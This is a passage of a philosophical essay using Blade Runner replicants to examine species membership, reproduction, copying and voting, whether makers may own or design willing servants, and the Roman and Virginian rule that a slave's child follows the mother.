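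*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats both principles and mentions possible exceptions. One comes from Shelly Kagan, who thinks that a severely disabled human can have a higher moral status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced her came close to producing someone with typical abilities. In this theory, a being's status depends partly on its origin. But if the theory applies to factories as well as wombs, it favours replicants, because a worker whose brain was damaged during assembly came close to having a mind like K's.

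### Could replicants belong to our species?

A better argument for the importance of Rachael's pregnancy relies on the biological species concept. In 1942 the biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species, roughly, as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. If replicants and humans can have fertile children together, then on this definition replicants have a good claim to be human. An owner who says that only humans have human rights would have to drop that claim or free the replicants.

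Blade Runner 2049 provides less evidence that replicants and humans are one species than the rebels think. If Deckard is himself a replicant, his daughter shows only that replicants can breed with each other, which a separate species could also do. If he is human, she would also have to be fertile to support the rebels' claim. Horses and donkeys can have offspring together, but they count as separate species because mules are nearly always sterile. Species are also defined by breeding between populations, and Deckard and Rachael are only one couple. Wolves and coyotes sometimes produce fertile pups, yet most biologists still count them as two species.

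K is also hard to classify by breeding. An infertile human belongs to the species because her parents did, but K has no parents and presumably can't have children. He would have to qualify by resembling replicants who can, which is a reasonable way to classify him but relies on similarity rather than breeding.

The species argument works only against someone who thinks that species membership confers rights. Schwitzgebel and Garza say this view wrongly fetishizes species membership. Suppose replicants had won their freedom through this argument, and geneticists then discovered that the next model had an extra chromosome and could not breed with humans. The discovery would change nothing about the new model's mind, but the new model would lose its claim to freedom. The argument is therefore a good reply to some slaveholders but a poor basis for replicants' rights.

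### Having had a childhood

Philosophers call the fact of having been born natality. In Shanahan and Smart's collection, Brian Treanor's chapter *Being-from-birth: natality and narrative* (2019) connects it with narrative, and the editors ask how it might shape someone's experience of being in the world. A human is born helpless among people who teach her to speak and who remember the beginning of her life, which she cannot. A replicant starts as an adult, and its childhood memories are either someone else's or invented.

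Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who made the term "natality" well known, linked it to action, arguing in *The Human Condition* (1958) that people can begin something new because each of them is a newcomer. K was not born, yet he ends by doing something that neither the company nor the police nor the rebels intended. He is a counterexample, at least in fiction, to the conclusion one might draw from Arendt that a being assembled to a plan can only carry out the plan.

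Missing a childhood is still a loss, and it probably affects what a replicant is owed. People who grew up in severe neglect missed much of what childhood provides, and others usually take this as a reason to do more for them. A newly made replicant could similarly have a claim to time and company before anyone expects it to work. *Blade Runner's Replicant Humanity*, a theology article, describes human existence as a lifelong process of self-formation. If so, a replicant starts the process late but still has most of it ahead.

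### Pregnancy as evidence

Reproduction might also matter as evidence of consciousness. Pregnancy requires hormones, a blood supply and an immune system that tolerates the fetus, working together for months, so a replicant who carries a human's child must have a body very like a human's. We mostly judge whether other creatures are conscious by how closely they resemble us, so this similarity should make a doubter somewhat more confident that she has experiences. Pregnancy is much weaker evidence of how well she reasons, since animals with limited reasoning, such as mice, also become pregnant.

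The child may be better evidence than the pregnancy that replicants have feelings. A sceptic can always say that engineers designed replicants to seem to have feelings, but can't say this of Rachael's daughter, because nobody designed her. If the child of two replicants grew up curious, affectionate and afraid of the dark, the sceptic would need another explanation, and the simplest is that she inherited a capacity for feeling from her parents. This is probably the best argument for the rebels' hopes.

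The ability to reproduce is only evidence of consciousness, and it doesn't favour fertile replicants over sterile ones. If Rachael's pregnancy suggests that bodies like hers are conscious, it suggests the same of a replicant with the same nervous system and no womb. Most observers would also learn little about K from the birth that they couldn't learn by talking to him.

### What parents can lose

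In Philip K. Dick's novel, the android Rachael tells Deckard that androids can't bear children, asks whether that is a loss, and says she has no way of knowing. A replicant who could have children would face questions that don't arise for Rachael. She might want a child or want not to have one, and if she had one, she would normally want to keep it and have a say in how it grew up.

Each of these interests gives an owner another way to wrong her. He could force her to breed, or sterilise her when he had enough workers. He could take the child away, or keep it close and threaten it whenever she disobeyed. An owner may treat a sterile worker just as badly, but not in these ways.

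The ability to reproduce affects which rights are useful to a person, but contrary to what the rebels think, it doesn't change her standing as a person. Bostrom and Shulman argue that two beings with the same moral status may deserve different treatment because their interests differ. For example, a right against forced pregnancy matters enormously to Rachael and hardly at all to K, even though they have the same moral status.

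Fertility and the wish for a family also don't always go together. Data could not father a child but raised a daughter, so a sterile being can have parental interests. A created being might also have no wish for a family. In Real Life, Sasha Geffen quotes the theorist Donna Haraway, whose cyborg "does not dream of community on the model of the organic family". Replicants' rights should not depend on whether they want what human parents want.

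This complicates the question of whether building sterile workers wrongs them. An owner who sterilises a fertile replicant takes away her ability to have children. A replicant who was sterile from the start never had that ability to lose, but if her makers gave her a longing for children and no way to have them, they knowingly caused her frustration. They could avoid this by leaving out the longing too. Whether that would be kind to her or merely convenient for them depends on what designers may permissibly do to a mind.

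In *Should Humans Dream of Designer Babies?*, Noll and Hubbard-Mattix assess Wallace's fertility programme using the Belmont Report, the American guidelines on the treatment of human research subjects. Its first principle, respect for persons, normally requires researchers to obtain subjects' informed consent. If replicants are persons, Wallace's experiments violate this principle because he doesn't seek their consent.

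Children also have interests of their own, including children who do not exist yet. Bostrom argues in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* that people should not set something in motion now if it will hurt someone who will exist only later. A plan to breed slaves would hurt the children born under it, so it would be wrong even before the first conception.

Being born to parents can also protect a child. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that parents have special duties to their own children that they don't have to others of the same moral status, and say that the creators of an artificial mind may have similar duties to it. Parents usually want to fulfill these duties, but Bostrom and Shulman worry that firms and states producing digital minds would lack normal parental sympathies. They argue that AI reproduction therefore needs regulation to prevent the creation of minds that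 would not have good enough lives. If a company let replicants raise their own children, the replicants would provide some of the parental concern that the company lacks.

### Slow families and fast copies

How much reproduction changes the number of artificial beings depends on how they reproduce. Bostrom and Yudkowsky list what people take for granted about human reproduction. A child combines the genes of two parents, who have limited influence on its character. It needs nine months in the womb and fifteen to twenty years to grow up, and it inherits none of its parents' knowledge. Rachael's daughter appears to fit this description in every respect.

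Given the hardware, an artificial intelligence could duplicate itself in the time it takes to copy a file. The copy would be mature at once and could start making copies itself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that a population might therefore double in minutes or hours.

Even a population that doubles much more slowly would soon outnumber one that grows through families. The table compares two populations that both start with 1,000 beings. One grows by 2 per cent a year, close to the human population's peak growth rate in the 1960s, and the other doubles every year.

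| Years | Growing 2% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,104 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 1,219 | 1,024,000 |
| 20 | 1,486 | 1,048,576,000 |

After twenty years, the first population has grown by about half and the second has reached roughly 1.05 billion. At 2 per cent a year, the first would need about 700 years to reach that size. In reality, land would limit the first population, and computers and electricity would limit the second. But a society that waited for the second population to reach its limits would already have been transformed.

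The ability to reproduce brings two ordinary moral rules into conflict. People generally think that couples may decide for themselves how many children to have. In richer countries, they also think that society must provide for children whose parents can't or won't. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload (a human mind transferred to a computer) that wants as large a clan as possible. It copies itself, and its copies want the same thing because they are identical to it. Soon the clan can't pay for its electricity and starts to receive welfare. If the clan keeps growing faster than the economy, either some of its members die or somebody stops them from copying themselves.

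A fund that can support 1,500 beings would cover the slower population in the table for all twenty years, but the faster one would outgrow it within the first year. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that rules such as reproductive freedom are "mid-level" principles, which work well in human conditions and may need to change when those conditions change.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider the same problem for a universal basic income. If everyone received an equal payment, rapid copying would push it below what a human needs to live, towards the much lower amount that keeps a digital mind running. If officials instead spent the money where it did most good, they might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism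 Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ideas. They define a "super-beneficiary" as an individual unusually good at turning resources into well-being, but one of their reasons for expecting such beings is that digital minds will be numerous. The distinction matters for replicants because a growing population has a larger total claim, even though none of its members is entitled to more than before.

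### Votes and limits on having children

Elections raise a similar problem, because a group could win them by multiplying quickly. In a country with ten million human voters, the doubling population in the table would hold a majority in its fourteenth year. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a being that can divide and merge at will. It splits into a million on the first of November, and each part claims unemployment benefit. They all vote on the second, and on the third they merge back into one being, which has a million payments and has elected its candidate.

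Beings that reproduce by having children are a much smaller threat to democracy than beings that copy themselves. If a population of 1,000 grew by 2 per cent a year and nobody died, it would add 486 beings in twenty years, but only about 40 of them would have reached a voting age of eighteen. They might also disagree with their parents, whereas a copy made the night before an election will almost certainly vote the way the original does.

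Shulman and Bostrom test possible restrictions by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit this, perhaps by issuing permits or by requiring prospective parents to put up a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might require anyone who did so to share one vote with the copies.

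The test is fair, and its result is clear for replicants who have children as Rachael did. They reproduce no faster than humans, so any limit on their families that humans would reject for themselves is discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom themselves warn that arguments for human privilege resemble those people once used to justify oppressing other human groups.

Having copies share one vote seems fair on the day of the copying, when they in effect hold the same opinions. Ten years later they may have different jobs and politics, but each would still have only a fraction of a vote because of how it began. A better rule might give each copy a full vote after the copies had lived apart for some time, though lawmakers would have to choose the period somewhat arbitrarily.

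A factory that built loyal adult voters could cause the same problem as copying minds. Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. They suggest that copies made through illegal mass-replication might have less political power, which would remove the incentive to make them. Reducing their power would also penalise beings who did nothing wrong, so limiting what Wallace may build seems preferable while there is still time.

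*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that such proposals are too conservative and too modelled on humans, as though one could adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic concepts no longer apply. This is a serious worry about minds that split and merge, since "one person, one vote" assumes that officials can count persons. It hardly affects replicants, who can be counted because each has one body.

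### Does being replaceable make a life matter less?

The ease of copying might also seem to make each copy matter less. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the Objection from Duplicability. They reply that makers could also build unique beings. That is enough for their argument, which needs only one possible case, but it doesn't answer the objection for beings that do have backups.

For beings that can be copied, much depends on how far the copies have diverged. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy may be the same person running in another place, rather than a new person. If so, deleting one of two copies ten minutes after a split might be like losing ten minutes of memory. Deleting one after ten years would end a decade of separate friendships and plans that no backup from before the split contains. Schwitzgebel and Garza think planned splitting could affect how people should share out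 dangerous jobs. They also mention Christopher Grau's idea that designers might give duplicable beings a weaker sense of where one self ends and another begins, so that sacrificing one for another would be less objectionable. Whether the sacrifice would be less objectionable depends on what those minds were like, not just on whether a backup existed.

Being artificial can also make a death worse. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare an eighty-year-old woman who has ten years left with an artificial twin who has a thousand, and who arguably loses far more by dying. Shulman and Bostrom write that an owner who can cheaply and instantly replace an older mind with the newest edition has a financial reason to do it often. Huge numbers of mature minds could then live only briefly when they could have lived for a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that these minds might have an especially strong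 claim to resources that would extend their lives.

The objection rests on confusing a being's value to others with what its own life is worth to it. A company that replaces a dead worker with an identical one may have lost nothing, but the worker has still lost her life. Likewise, nobody thinks a murder is less serious because the victim had an identical twin. In *Blade Runner 2049*, Wallace offers Deckard a new Rachael, made to look like the woman he loved, and Deckard turns her away. Accepting her would not have brought the first Rachael back, and the new replicant would have had a life of her own to lose.

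## Whether makers may own the persons they make, or design them to serve willingly

Wallace treats replicants as his because his company makes them. People usually own what they make if they got the materials honestly. Yet parents make children, in some sense, and hardly anyone thinks they own them. Perhaps parents don't really make their children, or perhaps something about persons stops their makers from owning them. Which explanation is right matters for replicants, because a company makes a replicant in a much fuller sense than any parent makes a child, so the first explanation may not rule out owning one.

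### Locke on parents and makers

John Locke discussed the question in the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), an attack on the royalist Robert Filmer. Filmer held that fathers have absolute power over their children and that kings inherited this power from Adam. One argument for the father's power was that he gives his children life. Locke answers that giving something doesn't always include a right to take it back. He also denies that fathers give life, which would require shaping the parts of a living creature, fitting them together and putting a soul into it. A father does none of this, and he can't explain how his child thinks or mend the child when something goes wrong. Locke adds that if begetting did give anyone a claim, the mother's would be at least as good, since she nourishes the child in her body.

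Locke thinks that only God makes people, and concludes in the Second Treatise that people belong to God and may not destroy one another. But he allows that someone who could build a living creature might have "some pretence to destroy his own workmanship", where "pretence" means a claim. Wallace's company might have such a claim over replicants, because it shapes their parts and fits them together.

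A follower of Locke could say that the company only rearranges materials that God created, so God is still K's maker. That won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the belief. She could also argue that Wallace doesn't fully understand his own work. He cannot get his replicants to conceive or say what is wrong with them, so by Locke's standard he is more like a father than a god. But K would then lose his freedom once the company understood how to make replicants well enough. Locke's first answer is stronger, because a giver may have no right to take back a gift, however much work went into it. A follower of Locke would still have to explain why life is that sort of gift.

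In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick thought Locke had set the standard for making something too high. Someone who plants a seed and waters it doesn't understand or control how the tree grows, but she owns the tree. Nozick suggested that to keep the principle that makers own what they make, Locke would need to hold that something about persons prevents their makers from owning them, but he did not work out what that might be.

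Susan Moller Okin used this problem to argue against Nozick in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). In his theory, people own what they produce from their own abilities and from materials they acquired fairly. A woman who is given sperm or buys it produces a child from that and her own body, so the theory seems to make her the child's owner. Since every human being so far has come from a woman's body, everyone would start life as someone else's property, and nobody would own themselves. Okin rejects the conclusion that mothers own their children and thinks a theory that leads to it must be wrong.

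A defender of Nozick can reply that all persons own themselves from the beginning, and that this overrides any claim their makers have. The reply is reasonable, but it protects replicants too. If being a person defeats the claim of a woman who carried a child for nine months, it is hard to see why it wouldn't defeat a company's claim to K, though the company could keep its factory and designs.

### The debt of existence

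An owner might argue instead that a created being owes its existence to its maker, so the maker may use it or end its life, provided the life has been worth living. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the Objection from Existential Debt. They compare it with a defence of eating humanely raised meat. A steer has several happy years, and the rancher would never have bred it without planning to kill it, so the arrangement as a whole may seem to treat the steer fairly.

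Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure about the steer, but they reject the argument when it is applied to beings with minds like ours. They imagine a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily until he is nine. The parents then decide they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They explain that he had eight good years and that they would never have had him if they had been obliged to support him until he was eighteen. The killing is monstrous even though everything the owner says about gratitude is also true of this child.

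Whether the boy owes his parents for his life does not depend on his species, so the owner cannot defend the claim by answering that the boy is human. The idea of a debt is also suspect, because people normally incur debts by agreeing to them, and K could not have agreed to anything before he existed. Even someone who asks a surgeon to save her life does not owe the surgeon the rest of her working life, only a fee and some thanks.

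Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making someone increases what the maker owes them. Deliberately creating a being makes a person responsible for its welfare, and choosing its character adds to that responsibility. They compare the maker's duties to those of an employer, a parent and a god. An employer's duties are usually too weak a model. A parent's fit best when the being depends on its maker and develops under the maker's influence, and a god's may fit when the maker has profound control over the being's mind and surroundings. A replicant can look after itself from the start, which makes the company that made it less like a parent. But the company, unlike a parent, chooses the replicant's memories and temperament, and perhaps its capacity for happiness.

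Schwitzgebel and Garza also apply these duties to anyone who buys and launches such a being or adopts it from a previous caretaker, so the police department would have taken on obligations to K when it acquired him. They hold citizens who knowingly accept laws that let others abuse artificial beings partly responsible as well. Frankenstein's creature claims these duties from his own maker when he tells Victor that he ought to have been his Adam.

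### What Bryson meant by "slaves"

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would instead avoid making such beings at all. In her best-known chapter on the subject, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) says that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own. She is writing about household robots and digital assistants. Her concern is for humans, who may waste their limited time and attention for relationships on machines. Armies and companies may also blame a robot for harm that is the fault of whoever built it or gave it orders.

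Bryson thinks owners should have no obligations to their robots, and that builders have a duty to make sure of this. Bryson says builders should not make robots that suffer, and should avoid humanlike bodies where they can. They should also continuously back up a robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a robot or a human from a fire. Wallace's company ignores all of this, since its replicants look human, seem to suffer and die permanently.

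In a 2015 blog post, Bryson applied her view to fiction. She considered the beings in *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* modified clones rather than robots. They would inherit the difficulties with subordination that apes have evolved, she argued, so owning them would be unethical and would damage them permanently. "Clones should NOT be slaves," she wrote. In a 2016 addition, she agreed that nobody should own a moral subject, a being to whom people have obligations. But she argued that the political and economic reality is that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects.

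Bryson predicts that manufactured beings will be owned, whereas Filmer's supporters claimed ownership as a right. The prediction is open to doubt, because a legislature could refuse to recognise title to a person, however much she cost to make. Still, it is a fair guess about companies that have already paid for the factory. It doesn't help an owner who has ignored Bryson's advice and made a person anyway. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, call that advice sensible and treat it as half of their own policy of making only beings whose status is clear, though they find the talk of slavery unhelpful.

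Bryson herself dropped the wording but kept her argument about what to build. According to the 2015 post, she had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, and thought the word "slave" would make it obvious that robots are not human. She then realised that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and stopped using the line in talks. In 2021 she added that her choice of metaphor might now seem insane, though electrical engineers had long used "master" and "slave" for parts of a system.

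Bryson's reason for not owning replicants depends on their sharing an ape's trouble with subordination. A company could try to design that out.

### Petersen's Person-o-Matic

Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, accepts that artificial people could matter as much as humans do, but thinks it may still be permissible to create them to do our chores. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes people to order. It can build robots, or it can assemble humanlike DNA and grow the result in an artificial womb. People made the second way would be rather like replicants, except that they would begin as babies.

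Petersen imagines a machine with a button that combines a couple's genes and produces an ordinary infant, which isn't very different from existing fertility treatment. Another button makes someone who is indifferent to tobacco or takes unusual pleasure in mathematics. Parents already try to encourage such tastes, and natural selection might produce them in the distant future. The machine could make an exact duplicate of one of those future humans. Petersen thinks it would be very odd if the original were free and the duplicate were not, when the only difference is that someone designed the duplicate.

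Buttons further along make a person who loves making others happy, or people who love folding laundry, driving passengers safely or keeping a sewage works in order. Petersen finds no principled reason to press the earlier buttons and not these. Sewage smells bad to us because of how we evolved, and a designed person could enjoy the smell. Such people would not be mere means to other people's ends, because they would also be pursuing their own.

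He accepts that the makers would have duties. If a laundry worker reasoned her way out of loving laundry, it would be wrong to make her continue. If people stopped wearing clothes and the laundry ran out, her makers would have to find her dirty clothes to wash. He rules out designing people who crave dangerous tasks or whose lives will predictably be miserable. He admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that the whole idea is "ethically fishy", but he doesn't trust the feeling, because people have had similar reactions to others of a different skin colour or religion.

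Petersen's argument therefore does not justify Wallace's actual business. K takes no obvious pleasure in killing replicants, the work is dangerous, and the police hunt replicants that stop obeying. The argument could justify only making a replicant that was built to obey, enjoyed obeying and could leave. Its critics have to explain why making such a replicant would be wrong.

### Obedience and autonomy

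Petersen quotes an objection by Mark Walker, who imagined a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, that is satisfied only when it is looking after your children and begs for the chance to do so. Walker calls it a "happy slave" because its makers have robbed it of the ability to choose its own life plan. Petersen replies that nobody chooses the desires they start with. If one person has a built-in passion for sculpture and another has an equally strong one for looking after your children, it is hard to see why the sculptor would be freer.

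Maciej Musiał objects more broadly that designing a person necessarily compromises her autonomy and her equality with others, because it turns her into a product. *The Ethics of Designing People* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) traces this objection to Jürgen Habermas's criticism of eugenics. If the objection is right, nobody may press the sculptor's button either. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) opposes making willing servants but thinks this objection goes too far. He doubts that he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him.

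Bales thinks willing servants would have impaired autonomy even in the most attractive case he can construct. His servants are happy, do nothing immoral and could leave at any time. Nobody has brainwashed them, because they have wanted to serve since they came into existence, and they want nothing else. He thinks their autonomy is impaired partly because of what they want. Such a servant cooks because someone else wants to eat and drives because someone else wants to be elsewhere. Bales compares it to a wife, described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though she, unlike the servant, presumably has a few wishes of her own.

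Bales also objects to how the servant came to have these desires. He accepts that everyone's desires have outside causes, but objects when the cause is another agent who has marked the servant out as a tool. To show that the history of a desire matters, he borrows an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is an easygoing one. The dean then hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. Although the two now think alike, Ann still seems autonomous and Beth doesn't.

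The comparison is imperfect because the dean overrode values Beth already had, whereas a new replicant has none to override. Bales has an answer in Mele's idea that people can be compelled by desires they are practically unable to shed. Humans have some of these, such as the desire for food, but they can give up many others. A being that wants only to serve has nothing that could lead it to reconsider.

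Bales's account of what servants want applies more clearly to a replicant built to obey than to Petersen's laundry worker. The laundry worker has an aim of her own that happens to be useful, and she would enjoy folding shirts whoever owned them. A desire to obey has no content until someone gives an order. A replicant with that desire could plant crops one day and kill the farmer the next, and "want" to do both. So even someone who accepts Petersen's argument about laundry could object to building replicants to obey. Bales would still object to creating the laundry worker if her makers gave her that taste only because it suited them.

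### Self-respect

Schwitzgebel and Garza's reply to Petersen begins with a cow from Douglas Adams's comic novels. The cow walks up to a restaurant table, recommends its own rump and is offended when a diner orders a salad. It consents to being killed and eaten, and looks forward to it. Schwitzgebel and Garza still think its makers did something wrong by giving it a mind as good as the diners', along with a conviction that its life matters less than their dinner. They propose that anyone who creates beings with full moral status should give them an appropriate sense of their own worth.

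Schwitzgebel and Garza apply this to a robot butler who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile, and to artificial soldiers who talk about seeing their families after the war but will throw themselves on any grenade to spare a human comrade. The short film *2036: Nexus Dawn*, a prelude to *Blade Runner 2049*, has a similar scene. Wallace wants officials to lift a ban on replicants. To show that his new model is obedient, he makes one choose between its life and his, and it cuts its own throat. Wallace presents this as evidence that the product is safe, but to Schwitzgebel and Garza it would suggest that he should never have designed the replicant that way.

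Petersen defends servitude but not suicide. Schwitzgebel and Garza respond that servants have often died young, and that someone who always puts his master first will not get the last place in the bomb shelter. They add that the butler's desires depend on his owner's but not the other way around, so if the owner changes his mind for no good reason, the butler has to change his too.

A manufacturer could meet part of this objection by building replicants that refused orders to harm themselves and that obeyed only during working hours. Many self-respecting people follow orders at work, and some die for causes they think are worth it. But they have lives and opinions outside their jobs, and the more of these a replicant had, the less it would be the obedient worker Wallace is trying to sell.

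### Time to choose other values

Schwitzgebel and Garza find another of their examples harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first thought is to dive into the Sun. It spends three days gathering data, takes intense pleasure in the work and dies. The mission is worthwhile, and Sun Probe doesn't think itself less important than anyone else. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other careers and eventually chooses the same mission. By the time it launches, it may be exactly like Sun Probe except for its memories. They think Second Probe chooses more freely, because it has had the chance to live with other values and reject them.

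They conclude that makers should give any being capable of reflecting on its values enough time and experience to do so, and let it change those values. A replicant that leaves the factory as an adult and starts work the same day is in Sun Probe's position. Its implanted memories may make its position worse, because Sun Probe knows how it came to want what it wants. A replicant might remember a kind teacher who taught it the value of duty, and trust that lesson without knowing that a designer wrote it.

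Petersen could repeat that if a naturally developed mind is free, so is an exact duplicate. Schwitzgebel and Garza claim only that Sun Probe's freedom is impaired. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, since Petersen also thinks that designed people must be able to reconsider their desires and stop serving. But Schwitzgebel and Garza require makers to give them a real opportunity to do so, not just to let it happen.

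Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that beings whose final values nobody can predict would be less useful and more dangerous. K's case supports this, since he stops obeying the company that designed him to obey. If the company couldn't prevent this in someone with a mind like his, it may have to choose between workers that can think for themselves and workers that reliably obey.

### Could the replicant have existed otherwise?

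All these objections suggest that the makers wrong the servant, but Petersen asks how they could. Before the laundry worker existed, there was nobody to harm. If her makers had pressed the sculptor's button instead, they would have made a different person, so her only alternative to this happy life was no life at all. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem, and Petersen admits that it leads to strange conclusions. In the fairy tale, for example, the miller's daughter promises her first child to Rumpelstiltskin. Without that promise she would not have married the king and the child would never have been born, so the promise seems to have harmed nobody.

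Whether a company harms a replicant by making him obedient might depend on how it manufactures him. Suppose the company grows a complete brain and installs obedience in the final week. The same replicant could have left the factory without it, so the company has harmed him much as it would harm a free man by drugging him into obedience. But if obedience is built into the whole design of the brain from the start, a replicant without it would arguably have been someone else.

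Petersen considers a similar case for robots, in which engineers could program one body as either a sculptor or a launderer. He denies that the same person could have been either. If the person were simply the body, he argues, dismantling it before anyone programmed it would harm a person, which he finds absurd. The argument is convincing for blank hardware but much less so for a living brain, which might already be having experiences before the company installed anything.

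It would be strange if the morality of making obedient workers depended on the order of steps in a factory. Petersen mentions one way to avoid this, which is to hold that an act can be wrong because it produces less well-being than an alternative, even if it harms no particular person. On that view, making the launderer instead of the sculptor might be wrong, but making both would not be, because the launderer only adds another worthwhile life. Petersen points out that if it were wrong to add lives that fall short of the best, most people would have to stop having children.

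Bales rejects the assumption that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier can wrong her even if she ends up no worse off. Bales also borrows Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems clearly wrong even if the child's life is better than never existing. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, lists several objections to making willing servants, including his own earlier objection that their designers show the vice of manipulativeness. If the fault lies in the designers' attitude, the objection holds even if the servant could not have existed otherwise. A company that invents childhood memories to keep its workers stable plausibly shows that vice.

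The nonidentity problem affects only the first thing Kavka's couple do, which is to conceive the child. That may leave nobody worse off, but selling the child leaves it worse off, because by then it exists and could have grown up free. Likewise, even if making K did him no harm, once he exists he is worse off each day the police keep him than he would be if they let him go.

A contented replicant might not want to leave. While it stayed willing, it would work whether or not anyone owned it. The owner would need ownership only to keep it working if it changed its mind, or to sell it, and the replicant's willingness to serve can't justify either use.

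Chomanski does not think making willing servants should generally be a crime, even if it is immoral. He describes a professor who wants an intellectual heir and steers a gifted student into graduate school by not mentioning other careers that would suit her. The professor behaves badly, but locking him up would be excessive. Slipping her a mind-control pill would be much worse, because it would override values she already had. An artificial person has no values to override before it is designed, so Chomanski thinks its designers are more like a professor who shapes a first-year student with no plans. He allows that extreme servility may be an exception.

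Chomanski's servants can overcome their desire to serve, though only with great effort. A replicant that would cut its own throat on command seems to fall under his exception. His argument also addresses only making willing servants. A law against owning them would still let a company build a willing worker, but not sell her or send the police after her if she left.

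## Slavery by descent and property in things that reproduce

If a company may own a replicant who can have children, lawyers have to decide who owns the children. Slaveholders settled this question for humans centuries ago, and patent courts have settled part of it for bacteria and seeds. Freysa, the rebel leader in *Blade Runner 2049*, expects a birth to make replicants their own masters, but there is very little legal precedent for that.

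### The child follows the mother

The usual rule for slaves was *partus sequitur ventrem*, Latin for "the offspring follows the womb". A child took the mother's status, whoever the father was. *The Institutes of Justinian*, a textbook that the Roman emperor issued for law students in 533, lists the ways someone could become a slave as birth to a slave mother, capture in war, and cases such as a free man colluding in his own sale to share the price. The list doesn't include manufacture, so a Roman lawyer would have had to invent a category for K, but a replicant's child would have fitted the existing rule.

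Justinian's lawyers thought that slavery was "against nature" and that everyone was free by natural law, but they kept slavery as an institution common to all nations. They leaned towards freedom in doubtful cases. A child was free if the mother had been free at any moment between conception and birth, since her misfortune should not harm the child.

In Roman law, a usufruct was the right to use someone else's property for a time and keep its "fruits". Someone with a usufruct in a flock, for example, kept the lambs. In the second century BC, jurists debated whether someone with a usufruct in a slave woman could keep her baby. Marcus Brutus argued that the holder of the usufruct could not, and his opinion prevailed. The reason given in Justinian's textbook is that it seemed absurd to count human beings as fruits when nature had provided all fruits for their sake.

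Watson (2003), in *Authority of Law; and Law*, takes this reasoning to be sincere. But the ruling did not free the baby, who went to the mother's owner. The mother stayed with the person using her labour, so the immediate legal effect was to separate them. Watson thinks that some owners would have sold the child or left it to die, and that mother and child might have stayed together for many years if the jurists had counted babies as fruit.

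Other scholars suggest less idealistic motives. One theory is that a man typically left his widow the use of his slaves and his son the ownership, and that the son had often fathered the slave's baby. Watson finds this theory attractive but knows of no ancient text that supports it. Whatever their motive, the jurists could insist that a slave's child, unlike a lamb, was a human being and still assign the child to an owner.

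### Virginia's act of 1662

English common law normally gave a child the father's status. This was a problem for Virginia's planters, because the children of enslaved women and Englishmen could claim to be free. Morgan (2018), in *Partus sequitur ventrem*, describes the case that seems to have forced the colony to address the question. Elizabeth Keye was the daughter of a free Englishman, Thomas Keye, and an enslaved woman whose name nobody recorded. Her status became unclear after her father died, and in 1655 she sued for her freedom. She won, but the judgment was overturned. She won again after William Grinsted, a lawyer and the father of her two children, took her case to the colony's General Assembly.

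In December 1662 the assembly closed that route. The act, as reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* (2020), made all children born in the colony "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". An editor added the Latin phrase to the text in 1819. Morgan thinks the act's link with Keye's case is self-evident. The act does begin by mentioning doubts about the children of Englishmen and black women, though it names nobody.

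Morgan argues that the legislators borrowed from the law of property and livestock, when they could have relied on English law about children born outside marriage, because they wanted to settle who owned the children. A thirteenth-century Spanish code, the *Siete Partidas*, had already explicitly compared an enslaved woman's child to a lamb, since each belonged to the mother's owner.

Parents knew well before 1662 that a child could be enslaved through its mother. In 1641 John Graweere, a black servant, had to buy his child out of slavery because the mother belonged to someone else. In 1658 Mihill Gowen, a freed man, received his son as a gift from the woman who owned the boy's mother, Rosa. Some parents hoped that baptism would protect a child, but in 1667 the assembly declared that it did not change anyone's status.

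Morgan focuses mainly on what this did to women. Owners profited from their pregnancies as well as their field work, and counted each child as an addition to the owner's estate rather than to the mother's family. Wulf (2023), in *Making Partus*, similarly describes how enslavers created "lineages of enslavement" that enriched their own heirs. Morgan also argues that enslaved women understood this system before legislators wrote it down. None of the women she discusses left an account of her thoughts, so Morgan infers them from what parents did. The inference is convincing for Keye, who sued, and more speculative for Rosa.

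### Births after the import ban

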